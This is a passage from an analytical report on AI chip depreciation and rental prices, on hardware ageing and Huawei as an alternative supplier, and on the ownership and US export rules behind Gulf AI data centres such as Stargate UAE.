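Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of AI development. In June 2026, 李 reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (*AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*) that the other three had not made the same change but that investors generally expected them to. The four companies' depreciation had nearly doubled in two years to about $116 billion a year, so a small change in the estimate now has a large effect on profit.

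The investor Michael Burry thinks the estimates are much too long. He calculated that the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Both men have money at stake, since Burry bets against companies he thinks are overvalued and Nadella runs one of the companies Burry criticised.

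Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable, but sees two other problems. American accounting rules do not require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, so one estimate can cover components that last for very different periods. The rules also apply a changed estimate only to later years, which delays the reporting of bad news. For example, a company might buy a $60,000 server, expect it to last six years, and discover after three that it will last only five. The company leaves the $10,000 of depreciation it reported in each of the first three years unchanged and reports $15,000 in each of the last two.

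When a chip earns its money may matter more than how long it lasts. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early and that no large cloud company's depreciation schedule reflects this. If earnings fall 30% a year, a chip makes about three-quarters of its six-year earnings in the first three years, but an even schedule assigns only half the cost to that period. Reported profits in the early years could therefore be too high even if six years is the right life.

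A Gulf host can infer from the accounting debate roughly when its American tenants plan to buy replacement chips. For chips that entered service in 2026, that would be 2031 or 2032. The debate is much less useful for estimating what the chips would be worth to the host in the meantime, which depends on what someone would pay to use them.

### Earning life

Nvidia's H100 was about four years old in September 2026, and its rental price was rising. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a report by the South Korean news site iNews24, gave prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity. The H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 an hour a month earlier. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were apparently renting older ones instead.

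The rental price then seems to have slipped, though that depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October price of $2.74 from an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Even at the lower price, an H100 that is busy 80% of the time brings in about $19,000 a year before costs, compared with its purchase price of roughly $30,000 when new.

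By late November rental prices were high again. The Blackwell B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer B300 had fallen to $10.85, but the H100 and its successor, the H200, had risen. Ornn had put the B200 at $6.75 in September, so if the two measures are comparable, its rental price rose by about 40% in less than three months.

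These prices count against Burry's view, at least so far, because chips about to become worthless would not rent for this much. But the prices also reflect a severe shortage, which could end. Rajgopal adds that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough to justify it.

Older chips may keep their customers even when new chips are plentiful. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with eight closed ones. The cheapest open model of a given ability did a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Ornn argues that demand for such models keeps older GPUs useful, though it trades GPU time and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Open models would also help a host in a dispute with Washington, because it could keep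 running the ones it had already downloaded even if OpenAI withdrew its models from Abu Dhabi.

The September prices also allow a rough check on the bargaining model. The H100 came out a little over two years before the B200 and earned 49% as much, which implies that a chip's earnings fall about 30% a year relative to the newest chip's. That is much closer to the model's faster rate than to its slower one. However, the H100's earnings in dollars were not falling, so a host that kept its chips during a shortage could earn far more from them than the faster rate suggests, until supply caught up.

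### Life at the frontier

Nvidia has released a new generation of AI chips about every two years. Blackwell followed the H100 in late 2024, and Rubin is due in the second half of 2026. Researchers compare chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power on paper. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so the B200 does about 75% more computation per watt.

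Nvidia claims that Rubin will deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chipmakers choose favourable tasks for such comparisons, so that figure is probably the upper end of what most users will see.

Suppose a host fills a 200-megawatt site, the size of Stargate UAE's first stage, with B200s when they are new, and then gets no more chips. The 200 megawatts covers the computing equipment but not cooling. If each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the site holds 100,000 chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares the site's output per watt with that of the best chips on sale, under three assumptions about progress.

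| Gain in output per watt | Share of the best after two years | Share of the best after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 75% every two years, as from the H100 to the B200 | 57% | 33% |
| 40% every year | 51% | 26% |
| 5.4 times every two years, as Nvidia claims for Rubin | 19% | 3% |

The last row assumes that Nvidia repeats its claimed gain with the generation after Rubin, which is a lot to expect. The first two rows are safer guides for general work. But Rubin's advantage may well be largest in serving big AI models to many users, which is what tenants would want to do in Abu Dhabi.

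Broken chips barely affect these figures. At Delta's replacement rates, the site would lose between 1,400 and 3,200 of its 100,000 chips in four years.

Output per watt matters more when power is scarce. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100, including cooling and its share of the server, costs about 10 cents an hour, a small part of the chip's rental price. An American company with a fixed grid connection may still scrap working H100s, because it could earn more by using the same power for new chips. A Gulf state with plenty of gas and sunshine has less reason to scrap them, and no reason if it cannot get new chips. It would then keep using the old ones and earn less than its competitors.

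A site without new chips would also have a shrinking share of the world's AI computing capacity. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued, the site's share would fall to 9% of its original level after two years and less than 1% after four.

Progress could slow. Nvidia has reportedly delayed the densest version of its next design, Rubin Ultra, to 2028. It is also reducing the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship chip because memory is expensive and hard to get. Slower progress would make installed chips age more gradually and give a host more time in a dispute.

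### Parts, software and engineers

A data centre needs more from its supplier than new chips. In Meta's Llama 3 run, 199 of the 419 stoppages had causes other than a faulty GPU or its main memory, including network faults and software bugs. If Washington stopped all support for a Gulf site, the site would struggle to fix some of these problems long before its chips wore out.

The host could probably replace ordinary parts at first. The networking is harder to replace because Nvidia designs much of it together with the chips. In Nvidia's current racks, each of the 72 GPUs can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Data leaves the rack at only 100 gigabytes a second per chip, according to Epoch AI. If the special switches connecting the GPUs inside a rack failed and the host had no spares, the GPUs would still work but would be much less useful for large models. The host could take switches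 from other racks, or stock up on spares before any dispute began.

After a cut-off, the host's existing software would keep working but gradually go out of date. This includes drivers, which let the operating system control the GPU, and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Even customers in good standing eventually lose support for older chips. In August 2025, Nvidia released a version of CUDA that no longer supported the V100, eight years after the chip's launch. A host that had been cut off would face the same problem sooner, because AI developers write new models for current software.

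A host that lost access to software updates could give up a lot of performance. Epoch AI notes that the software used to run models can change the performance of identical hardware by more than a factor of ten. Much of that software is open source, so a host could keep downloading it. But the layers closest to the chip are Nvidia's own, and outsiders would struggle to match the company's improvements to them.

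The host has even fewer options with firmware, the software built into the chip and its circuit boards. Nvidia signs its firmware digitally, and the hardware rejects code without a valid signature, so only Nvidia could fix a security flaw in the firmware. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so a cut-off should not turn the machines off. But a government might hesitate to put sensitive data on thousands of machines it could not patch.

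If resupply stops, a host may miss the engineers first. Keeping 100,000 accelerators busy on one job takes people who can find a failing cable or a slow chip among thousands of components, and many of those people work for Nvidia or the tenant. Iran had a similar problem with its F-14 mechanics. Unlike firmware, though, this expertise is something G42's staff can gain by running large clusters alongside American companies.

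### Buildings and power plants

The rest of a data centre ages more slowly than its chips. Owners typically expect a building to last 25 to 40 years and large cooling equipment 15 to 25. Gas-fired power plants usually run for 30 or 40 years, and the reactors at Barakah are designed to run for 60.

These long-lived parts cost less than the equipment, which accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, according to 李. Suppose a host spends $20 billion on equipment that lasts five years and $10 billion on parts that last 25. If prices stayed the same, it would spend $100 billion on equipment over those 25 years, ten times as much as on everything else. When the site opens, the host has spent nearly all it ever will on the long-lived parts but only a fifth of what it will spend on equipment.

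The buildings may also become outdated faster than their owners expect. Cottier and Bye write that modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. They studied satellite pictures of a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, and concluded that one zone probably does not house powerful AI chips because it has far fewer cooling towers. A Gulf hall built for the racks of 2026 might need new cooling and wiring before it could take those of 2032. The shell, the land and the power plant would still be useful, but the host would need to know Nvidia's plans early enough to prepare.

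### Other American chips

Several companies besides Nvidia make accelerators. AMD sells the closest rivals to Nvidia's GPUs. Cerebras, a Californian company, makes a processor the size of a dinner plate, and Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, has started to sell accelerators for running trained AI models. Google and Amazon design their own.

All these companies are American, so buying from several of them would protect a host against an Nvidia price rise or a shortage of one model, but not against a US government decision to restrict exports. US export rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so there is no obvious European or Asian alternative.

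Cerebras depended on G42 for more than 80% of its revenue in 2023, which would have given G42 strong leverage over price, delivery and support. But Cerebras still needed the US government's permission to ship its most powerful systems to the UAE.

A host that uses chips from several makers also needs separate software, spare parts and specialists for each. The extra work might be worthwhile if the host mainly fears Nvidia's prices. If it mainly fears Washington, it needs a supplier outside American control, and the most capable one is Huawei.

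### Could Huawei supply the Gulf?

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's total. Because each is much less powerful than an Nvidia chip, they add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million (6% at the top of the estimate's range). Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, say that US export controls limit both the quality of Huawei's chips and the number it can make.

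A Gulf host would need Huawei only to fill its own data centers, not to match Nvidia worldwide, but those data centers are very large. Matching the 200-megawatt site in the example would take 28% of Huawei's 2026 output, and matching a full gigawatt of B200s would take more than all of it.

Huawei's chips also need more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000) and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. At the central estimate, 200 megawatts of the same chips would provide about 95,000 H100-equivalents, or 38% of what the example site had when new. A host would therefore lose computing capacity by replacing working B200s with Huawei's current chips, even if the B200s were several years old.

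The Gulf could instead build more halls and run more chips, as China does. Matching the example site would take about 330,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and 525 megawatts. The Gulf could find the power more easily than the chips. Huawei had sold only about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, and many of those depended on foreign memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and on any memory it can smuggle in.

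Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a single data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The shortage has pushed up prices. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reported that quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months.

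Huawei says it is not ready to expand abroad. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put off the worldwide launch of its AI chips. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Huawei could not meet demand even in China and would serve Chinese customers first, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu added that it does supply a limited number of customers abroad. Huawei has also explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and The Straits Times describes it as leading a campaign, with Beijing's backing, to export Chinese AI technology. A modest shipment to the Gulf is therefore possible if the Chinese government is willing to make a Chinese buyer wait.

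Such a shipment might be enough to run open models for ministries, hospitals and state companies, but it would not keep OpenAI or Microsoft as a tenant, and neither company would be likely to use the chips anyway. Software also hinders the most ambitious uses. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia for training. DeepSeek has since released tools that let developers use the same code on both companies' chips, so the software gap is narrowing.

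Xu argues to Chinese buyers that Huawei's chips are slower than imported ones but that nobody can cut off the supply. A Gulf buyer would not have that assurance, because it would depend on Beijing instead of Washington and would rank behind Huawei's customers at home. G42 removed Huawei equipment to satisfy the United States, and if it bought Huawei chips, it would also risk losing its American licences well before Chinese chips could replace the lost supply.

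Huawei could supply more and better chips by the end of the decade. It plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The next model, the 970, should come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, about four years after the B200 came out. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

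The accelerators that Abu Dhabi installs in 2026 and 2027 will come up for replacement in the early 2030s, when Huawei may for the first time have chips to spare. Nvidia will have newer chips by then, and its best customers will still prefer them. But a host deciding whether to resist an American demand would need only enough decent chips to make a cut-off bearable.

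## Who owns the Gulf's chips and what US export rules allow

Stargate UAE, the best-known AI project in the Gulf, seems to contain little American property that the UAE could seize. G42 is paying for the buildings and probably owns the chips. Microsoft has spent billions of dollars on data centres elsewhere in the UAE, so it looks much more like the oil companies Vernon had in mind. Since July 2026, US export rules have let some recipients in the UAE import AI chips without a licence, while shipments to Saudi Arabia still need one.

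### Stargate UAE

G42 is funding the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will run the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names Khazna as the developer. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the first two buildings, which will provide 200 megawatts, were complete by early December 2026. They still need commissioning, the testing before normal operation. Khazna is preparing to build the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

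The ownership of the chips is less clear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but notes that Oracle might be buying some or all of them. In October 2025, the US government approved chip exports to the UAE for Oracle and other American companies. G42 got none in that round, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The companies have not published their contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI has agreed to stay or what it would owe if it left early.

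Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will cost $7.6 billion and the full gigawatt $37.9 billion. Equipment typically makes up two-thirds of the cost, which would put about $5 billion of it in the first stage. If G42 turns out to own the chips, nearly all of the $7.6 billion is Emirati money. In a dispute, OpenAI would then lose the use of the computing power but little property.

G42 has not said who owns the ten square miles of land. The campus will use solar, gas and nuclear power, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). At full size, it could need a quarter as much power as the UAE now uses, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). State companies run Abu Dhabi's electricity system, so the host government controls the supply, but the price of the power and the contract terms are not public.

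Even the location of the later stages is uncertain. In September, Reuters reported that the war with Iran had made the UAE reconsider how and where to build the 5-gigawatt project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### Microsoft's sites in the UAE

Microsoft (2025) expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2025. That included more than $4.6 billion of capital spending on data centres and its $1.5 billion stake in G42. It planned at least another $5.5 billion of capital spending by the end of 2029, which would bring the total for data centres to more than $10 billion.

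Microsoft owns the chips. Under licences from the Biden administration, it built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country. In September 2025 the Trump administration allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 as GB300s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell. A GB300 has roughly eight times the computing power of an A100, so this probably allows only about 7,500 actual chips.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said these chips would go into the company's own data centres, according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US15bln in UAE*. But cloud companies often call rented buildings their own, and Patel and colleagues describe Microsoft as G42's biggest customer. Microsoft did not say how it split its capital spending between chips and buildings, or who owns the land. If most of the money went on chips, Microsoft's exposure will shrink quickly unless it keeps adding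 new ones.

### Humain's projects in Saudi Arabia

Humain both owns chips and acts as a landlord. By August 2026 it was serving customers with AMD accelerators, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced plans with Nvidia for another 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain borrows some of its money, and Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported a deal with Infra, the Saudi state infrastructure fund.

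Humain is also planning a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that the site will use Nvidia chips but doesn't say who will own them. At Stargate UAE's estimated cost per megawatt, the site would cost about $19 billion. If xAI buys the chips, it could soon have more to lose in Saudi Arabia than Microsoft has in the UAE. If Humain buys them, xAI would be a tenant, much like OpenAI.

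| Layer | Stargate UAE | Microsoft in the UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Power | State-run grid; terms not disclosed | State-run grid; terms not disclosed | State-run grid; terms not disclosed |
| Building | G42, through Khazna | Microsoft or a landlord | Humain or a partner, depending on the site |
| Chips | Probably G42, possibly Oracle | Microsoft | Humain for its own cloud; not disclosed for xAI or the unnamed customer |
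| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft | Humain for its own cloud; not disclosed elsewhere |
| User | OpenAI | Microsoft's customers | Humain's customers, xAI and an unnamed US company |

### When the host has already paid

When Saudi Arabia took over Aramco, it kept the American companies on to provide technical services and buy much of the oil. The UAE seems to be starting from that position at Stargate UAE, with Emirati ownership and American operators and customers, so it has almost nothing left to nationalise.

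But G42 has taken on a risk that the oil companies bore in Vernon's account. If its $5 billion of equipment loses 35% of its value in the first year, G42 loses $1.75 billion, even if its relationship with OpenAI stays good. It has to earn that back in rent while there is still enough demand for the chips.

This gives the tenant some leverage too. If OpenAI left, G42 would need another customer able to use 200 megawatts, and the two governments reserved the campus for American hyperscalers and other approved cloud providers. During a shortage, OpenAI's threat to leave would be weak because Microsoft or Google might take the space within weeks. In a glut, OpenAI could ask for a lower rent, and G42 might have to agree. A long lease with a large penalty for leaving would protect G42, but the lease terms are unpublished.

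Microsoft is closer to the traditional case. It has put its own chips on the host's territory and cannot operate them without the host's electricity. But unlike an oil well, the chips could be shipped home or to another country if Microsoft had warning and permission to move them.

### Chip ceilings and matching investment

The US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. They reportedly set a ceiling of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Patel and colleagues say a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies.

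At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 500,000 chips would use one gigawatt, and G42's 100,000 would use the full power capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. Nellis, reporting for Reuters in May 2025, also expected about 100,000 Nvidia chips in that stage.

A full 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 2.5 million chips. If each lasted five years, the UAE would need 500,000 a year just for replacements, which would use up the entire annual ceiling. Later chips will use more power each, so the campus would need fewer of them, but the UAE would always need American permission for a very large order.

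In return, the UAE agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States, and the first licences under the framework followed that agreement, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls these "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. If that means a dollar invested in the United States for each dollar invested in Abu Dhabi, the first gigawatt would commit the UAE to about $38 billion. Neither government has published the formula, and it is not known whether money that G42 had already put into American data centres counts.

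G42 got its first approval under the framework in November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That many chips would use about 70 megawatts, or roughly a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them.

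The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* (2026). That was a year after the two presidents unveiled the campus.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which exports need a licence. On 10 July 2026 it moved the UAE out of two restrictive groups and into A:5, the group for close partners, partly to reward Emirati support in the war with Iran (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register).

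BIS does not enforce the licence requirement for AI chips for most countries in A:5, but it does for the UAE. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the UAE's upgrade to A:5 "does not by itself free up AI chip exports". A company still needs a licence to send AI chips there unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Needs a licence for AI chips? | When the approval ends |
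|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No set date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No set date |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all others not on the list | Yes | – |

Core42 is G42's cloud-computing company. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is not on the list, but BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. Khazna is not listed by name either. This should not matter while Khazna only provides the building, but it could if Khazna wanted its own chips.

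The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two companies would have to apply again if they failed to become US companies by 6 April 2027. Under the stricter note in the list itself, their approval ends automatically on that date, whether or not they have become US companies, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 would therefore be wise to get a written extension even if it becomes a US company.

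BIS did not define "US company". Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026), interprets the term as a company headquartered in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that Emirati officials have reportedly promised more than a US headquarters, including majority ownership by American investors.

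American ownership of G42 would give Washington more control over the company, as Leber and colleagues point out. But the chips and buildings that G42 owns in Abu Dhabi would then belong mostly to Americans. The UAE would be hosting the kind of large foreign investment that Vernon described, and its government would have more American property to threaten.

If G42 does not become a US company, it can ask BIS to approve it anyway. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to tell the company. To be sure of an answer by 6 April, G42 would need to apply by about 2 March. BIS will consider national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance record, which leaves it free to refuse for almost any reason.

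The deadline also comes at a bad time for G42, soon after the first two buildings open and when Khazna has started spending on the next ones. The supplier will therefore be well placed to ask for new terms.

### What the host gains from the other approvals

The UAE's government agencies have no such deadline. If G42's approval lapsed, a ministry could still order accelerators without a licence, so the UAE could keep its most sensitive government work running while it argued with Washington about G42.

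The ministry would need a licence to pass the chips to G42, because the licence requirement also covers transfers within the UAE. It might not be able to hire G42 to run them, since the agencies' approval does not extend to their contractors. It would need its own engineers or a listed American company to run the chips. An agency is therefore a reasonable substitute for G42 in running the state's own AI systems, but a poor one in renting computing power to customers around the world.

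The eight American companies could also keep bringing chips into the UAE. The test for AI chips depends on who receives and who uses them, not on who pays, so G42 could perhaps still finance accelerators that Oracle received and OpenAI used, though a cautious exporter would ask BIS first. G42 might still be able to fill its data halls, but it would have to rely on American companies to do so.

The supplier therefore cannot cut off the whole country just by letting the April date pass. BIS would also have to remove the agencies and the American companies from the list, which would hurt Microsoft and Oracle and look much more hostile. But it could do so quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for public comment and a delay before taking effect. The July rule took effect the day BIS announced it. An approval without an end date is more valuable to the host than one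 that expires, but BIS can still withdraw it.

The rule does not limit the number of chips. Leber and colleagues write that companies such as G42 can now buy "millions of AI chips", but G42 can do so only until April, by which time Nvidia will have had less than nine months to fill its orders. BIS mentioned the matching investments when it announced the rule, and although they are not a legal condition of the list, an official deciding whether to renew G42's approval would surely ask about them.

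### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's status. The kingdom remains in group D:4, one of the groups for which BIS enforces the licence requirement. Humain needs a licence for its chips, and Amazon and xAI need one to install their own there. In Saudi Arabia, unlike in the UAE, Washington can stop deliveries to both the host and its American tenants without changing any rule.

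Humain's known export permission covers about 6% of the chips it planned to buy. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s on the same day that Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hancock. Humain's October 2026 plan for around 27,000 GPUs would fit within that limit only if enough of it remains unused. The AMD systems may also count towards the limit, because the department set it in GB300 equivalents.

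For now, tenants can bring chips into the UAE without a licence but not into Saudi Arabia, which should help Abu Dhabi attract them. Riyadh may not accept this for long. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for what the UAE got. Saudi negotiators can cite the UAE's approvals as a precedent, and American companies that want to build in the kingdom have a reason to support the Saudi request.

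### Chips that have already arrived

Export rules are strongest before a chip leaves the United States, though American law still applies to it in principle afterwards. A company needs permission to send a controlled chip on to a third country or to transfer it to a UAE user who is not on the list. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who can check on shipments. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in 2025 that checking for smuggled chips only required visiting a data centre and counting the server racks.

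A physical inspection can confirm that the chips are there, but not who is using them over the internet. The US government had used licence conditions to control such use, including limits on remote access from China. Leber and colleagues say these limits no longer apply. This is consistent with a general provision of the export regulations, which frees a buyer from an old licence's conditions once the same item no longer needs a licence. The July rule therefore seems to have weakened American control over chips that G42 already had. The old conditions might not return if G42's approval lapsed in April.

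The rule also does not require G42 to give back anything if its approval ends. G42 could presumably keep running the chips it had, while new deliveries stopped. BIS could go further and put G42 on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence for most American technology. That would cut off parts, software and technical support as well as new chips.

Congress is considering several bills to tighten control over exported chips. One of them, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require chipmakers to build in a way to verify a chip's location. This would help to catch smugglers, but it would not help Microsoft if an Emirati ministry took over its data centre, because the company would already know where the chips were.

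The export rules are particularly weak against seizure by a government agency. If a state-owned company took Microsoft's chips, it would be using them without a required licence, and any American company that helped it could face penalties. But government agencies are approved to receive such chips, so a seizure by the defence ministry might not break the licence requirement. It would still break other laws and probably end the approval.

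### American owners' legal protection

The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Such a treaty normally bars a government from taking foreign-owned property without compensation, and lets the owner bring a claim before international arbitrators without waiting for its own government to act. US trade and investment agreements with the two countries mostly provide for regular talks, and they do not give Microsoft or xAI a right to sue.

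An American company may be able to use another country's investment treaty with the UAE. The UAE has many such treaties, including one with Britain, and they usually cover movable property as well as land. If Microsoft held its Emirati data centres through a British subsidiary, that subsidiary might be able to bring a claim. The company would have to set this up before a dispute was foreseeable, because arbitrators have rejected claims by investors who restructured too late. It is not publicly known whether any of the tenants has done this.

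The UAE's constitution and Saudi Arabia's Basic Law both allow the state to take private property only in the public interest and with fair compensation. But a company could hardly count on a local court to enforce those limits against a ruling family in a dispute about national security.

Contracts may be more useful. They can send disputes to arbitrators in London or Singapore, and both Gulf states have joined the convention under which courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' awards. But a contract with G42 or Humain does not necessarily bind the government behind it. Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between Microsoft and G42 is a contract between the two companies, written in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft describes it as covering security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers, but does not mention any protection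 for its own property.

Suing in American courts would be difficult because foreign governments are usually immune there. An exception covers property taken in violation of international law, but it requires a commercial connection with the United States. A ministry, the kind of body that is exempt from the chip licence requirement, would probably fall outside this exception if it kept the chips in Abu Dhabi. Core42 would be easier to sue because a court could reach the data centres it runs in Texas and New York.

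If OpenAI owns no chips in Abu Dhabi, its claim would be for breach of contract and the cost of finding computing elsewhere. A host could also hurt the company without breaking the contract, for example by delaying visas for its engineers.

Even a strong legal claim would take years to resolve. The London court ruled on Russia's leased aircraft more than three years after their owners lost them. Fast-ageing chips would lose about three-quarters of their value in that time. Compensation would normally be based on the chips' value when the owner lost them, so the delay need not ruin the owner financially. But an AI company needs computing power immediately during a shortage, and compensation paid years later would not replace it.

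The best protection against seizure may be the Gulf states' property in the United States, which Washington could freeze. After Iran's revolution in 1979, President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. The settlement that followed used some of that money to pay American claims, and a tribunal in The Hague awarded the claimants more than $2 billion. BIS puts Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, and the matching investments will add to it. A freeze would be an extreme measure against a military partner and would frighten other foreign investors. But any Emirati official thinking of seizing $10 billion of Microsoft's data centres would have to consider that risk.

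## What each side has conceded since 2023

Washington and Abu Dhabi settled most of their terms before any chips were running on the new campus, so their concessions since 2023 are good evidence about the first bargain but weak evidence about what happens once the money is sunk.

| Date | Who conceded | Concession | State of the Abu Dhabi campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | G42 | Dropped Huawei equipment and accepted audits by Microsoft | Not yet announced |
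| March 2025 | UAE | Pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States | Not yet announced |
| May 2025 | United States | Withdrew a rule capping chip exports and agreed a ceiling of 500,000 chips a year | Ceremony only |
| May 2025 | UAE | Agreed to matching investments and American operators | Ceremony only |
| November 2025 | United States | Licensed up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Two buildings partly built |
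| February 2026 | G42 | Agreed to let US officials monitor its clusters | Two buildings under construction |
| From March 2026 | UAE | Supported the United States in its war with Iran | Two buildings under construction |
| July 2026 | United States | Eased export controls and freed G42 from chip licences until April 2027 | Two buildings under construction, first chips in the country |
| September 2026 | G42 | Reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to American companies | Two buildings under construction, first chips in the country |

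Microsoft was already running accelerators elsewhere in the UAE, so some American capital was at risk throughout, though none of it is known to have been on the campus.

### Giving up Huawei

In October 2023 the Biden administration extended its licence requirement for AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. G42 had built its infrastructure partly with Chinese companies, including Huawei. In December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China.

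Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. By then G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and moved work to Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Microsoft also got a seat on G42's board and the right to audit how the company used American technology.

Like General Motors in 1919, G42 gave up its outside option to reassure a supplier. It did so 19 months before it got its own American licence. The loss was probably modest at first, because Huawei could not have supplied a large AI campus, but it could grow if Huawei has chips to spare in the 2030s.

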